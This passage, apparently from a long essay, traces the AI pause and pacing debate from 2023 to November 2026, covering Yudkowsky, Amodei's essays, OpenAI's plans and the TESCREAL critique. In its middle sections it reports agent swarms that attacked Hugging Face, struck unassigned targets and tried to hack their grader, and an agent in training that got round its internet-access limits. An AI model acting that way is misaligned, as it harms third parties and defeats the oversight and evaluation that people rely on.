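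No leading laboratory paused, and Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, the month the letter appeared. But the letter made it respectable to discuss a delay, and that May Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners founded PauseAI the same spring and began holding small protests outside AI companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Support for the ban extended well beyond the circles that had attended the Singularity Summits, and the signatories included scientists, clergy and the populist strategist Steve Bannon.

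Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, in *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt. He wanted governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI and cap the computing power anyone may use, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He was asking for an international law that states would enforce by force, as they already threaten to do over some weapons, though critics took it as a call for violence. But accepting a risk of nuclear war makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain that AI would otherwise kill everyone.

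He explained that certainty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the machine's answers score well, and nobody chooses or can read the goals that result. This is the same problem as in the story of the tanks and the cloudy days, on a vast scale. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue alien goals and kill people as a side effect. They want a treaty under which inspectors monitor any collection of chips more powerful than about eight of the best from 2024, and a ban on research that would let people develop advanced AI with fewer chips.

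In 2009 Yudkowsky still hoped that a small group would finish the theory of Friendly AI first. He has kept his premises about alien goals and a single chance to get things right, but he has lost that hope. By 2022 he was writing that humanity would not solve the problem in time, and neural networks, which he had disliked for their opacity, had beaten every other method. The remaining option was a worldwide halt, which he had once ranked as the hardest strategy, though large data centres had since made it a little easier to enforce. He has also changed his mind about improving human intelligence. In 2006 he thought it would arrive too late, but a halt would provide the time for it.

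### The laboratories talk about pacing

In January 2026 Amodei, who ran Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of AI in which he told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way and calling for extreme actions without evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and objected that Amodei was using the word as a slur against anyone much more worried than himself.

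In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared the same month. By August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the AI race had "sort of paused", though without any formal agreement, and compared it to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and Hassabis had proposed an industry body to test them.

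On 12 September Amodei himself called for slower progress, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents struck at targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

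He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

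Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks and badges at Anthropic and could publish findings the company disliked. The second step needed an exemption from US antitrust law, because competitors may not normally agree to slow down. For the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on self-improving AI and compared it to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles. Infobae complained that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, and that every part of the plan that would slow AI depended on someone else.

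Amodei also wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense back then", because nobody could have said what to do with the time. He compared studying the safety of such weak models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought current models, however, offered a wealth of information about what can go wrong. This is close to Goertzel's 2010 plan to learn from early systems. The Hugging Face attack supports both Goertzel's hope that machines would fail visibly while people could still recover and the Institute's fear that training gives machines aims their makers did not intend.

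If, as Amodei argued, a delay is most useful just before machines become dangerous, it will come when companies have the most to lose from it and governments have the most to fear from rivals. A pause in 2023 might have taught researchers little about alignment, but it could have produced the inspectors and agreements that he was now urgently asking for.

Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Musk's record after the 2023 letter is a reason to wait for a fuller commitment from him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said his company had already delayed a model for safety reasons.

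OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reports differ on what caused the second pause. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the company acted after its safeguards had failed. Altman had always assumed that a laboratory which stopped would fall behind, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost".

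President Trump refused to slow the industry as a whole and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it sets no limit on the speed of development. It includes a weak form of the first of Amodei's three steps and neither of the others.

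### November 2026

Two months after the pledges, however, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The estimate came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI, which had studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR thought AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself, but that the pace could rise further. Anthropic removed much of the detail from METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that describing what caused the speedup would help others go faster. Yudkowsky had worried about publishing ideas for the same reason, but secrecy also makes METR's estimate harder for others to check.

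Later that month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way to measure progress so that rivals could limit it together. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that the idea came as METR-style evidence of AI speeding up AI research, and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, were alarming many people in the industry. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

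(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive words, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

A single number is attractive because companies could agree on a threshold without revealing how they reached it, but it is hard to compare between laboratories. A model that processes a word whole and gives it a probability of 1/100 has a perplexity of 100 on that word, while one that splits the word in two can give it the same probability and have a perplexity of 10. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admitted this difficulty, and also that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also lacks a natural point of comparison with people. In a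 2022 experiment, humans predicted the next word worse than even quite small language models.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman proposed using perplexity, along with other tests, to set limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before they crossed each threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence grew. They argued that even an AI with perfect goals might escape human control if nobody could understand it. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. Brockman had helped to fund the campaign against strict regulation a year earlier. Altman admitted that the position did not come naturally to him: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

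Amodei had published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), a few hours earlier. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", for reasons similar to McGinnis's: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and careful people can build it safely. But he now wanted a law, and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists its five principles: risk assessments before training, independent tests, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a regulator with the power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. Under OpenAI's plan, the laboratories would instead agree on the limits among themselves. Diario TI noted that the plan did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

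The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. This wait would keep the runaway curve that Yudkowsky calculated in 1996 from reaching infinity at a finite date. With a 90-day wait, ten steps would take at least 900 days, or about two and a half years, however fast the machines think. But the rule doesn't limit the size of each step, and a company that improved one model continuously could argue that it never had a new one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which would allow ten steps in 140 days.

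Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter added that the company was making other costly changes and had moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security.

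The delay is modest compared with METR's finding. A company working at twice last year's speed would still do about 1.8 times last year's work if it lost six weeks entirely, and Anthropic did not stop all its other research. A sceptical blogger at Tech Trenches pointed out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that the company had disclosed the delay to investors in October, before its shares began trading on 19 November, and that nobody outside could check the original date or the new one. He did believe that something had been delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The lack of outside verification is a reasonable complaint about any promise to slow down, and it is the best argument for the embedded evaluators.

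Other critics questioned Amodei's motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argued that the rules would hold back his competitors while people connected with Anthropic and effective altruism did the auditing. This is a real potential conflict of interest, which a government could reduce by choosing auditors without such ties. But a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer, and Anthropic would have to obey the same law. From the cautious side, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was racing towards superintelligence while also trying to lead a race to better safety practices. He thought even the best of these practices were still woefully inadequate, which makes them a poor justification for racing towards superintelligence. People had made the same objection to founding the careful laboratories.

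Some critics now accused Anthropic of "Handoverism", a plan to let machines take over gradually. In *AI #196*, his weekly survey, Mowshowitz replied that the company had no plan. If nobody could build superintelligence without handing it power, he wrote, perhaps nobody should build it. The founders of e/acc had looked forward to the handover, but most people in the 2026 argument said they wanted to avoid it.

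The prospects for a law depended on the new Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that the Democrats would take control of both houses in January after midterm elections in which voters showed their unhappiness about AI. Their leaders wanted to pass a bill, but the White House would probably not welcome it.

### Whether both camps share one ideology

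Some outside critics think both sides belong to the same family of movements. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. In a 2024 paper they argued that these movements grew out of one another, share ideas that go back to twentieth-century eugenics, and have led companies to pursue an AGI that nobody needs. Torres had already described e/acc as another member of the family, differing from the doomers mainly over how dangerous AGI is.

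Much of this is right as a history of the people around the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil, Goertzel, Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared mailing lists, donors and hopes, and Yudkowsky changed sides without giving up his vision of the future. The connection with eugenics is looser. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist, and Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. But coercive control over who may have children differs from letting people choose to alter themselves, and neither has much to do with whether a machine's goals are safe.

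James Hughes, the sociologist whom Hibbard had wanted at the first Summit, responded in 2023 with the AI researcher Eli Sennesh. They thought the acronym worked like a conspiracy theory, because it grouped people who disagreed deeply and blamed each for the worst of the others. It also left out left-wing futurists such as Hughes.

A new estimate of the risk was enough to move the young Yudkowsky from one camp to the other, as we would expect if the two camps shared one ideology and differed only about the risk. Jezos and bayeslord do not think the survival of humans is essential, and Bannon and the clergy who asked for a ban in 2025 do not want a posthuman future at any level of risk, so a new estimate is much less likely to move them. Bengio came to the subject from ordinary academic research on neural networks. The acronym fits the circle of 2008 better than either coalition that formed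 after 2022.

Gebru and Torres have a better point when they argue that engineers should build systems for particular tasks, which people can define and test, and stop treating AGI as a goal. Accelerationists and most of the cautious had left that option out, arguing for years about when to build AGI and who should build it. Yudkowsky and Soares now want nobody to build it, at least until people are much wiser, so the criticism no longer applies to them in the same way. It does apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose plans of November 2026 both assume that the work will continue.
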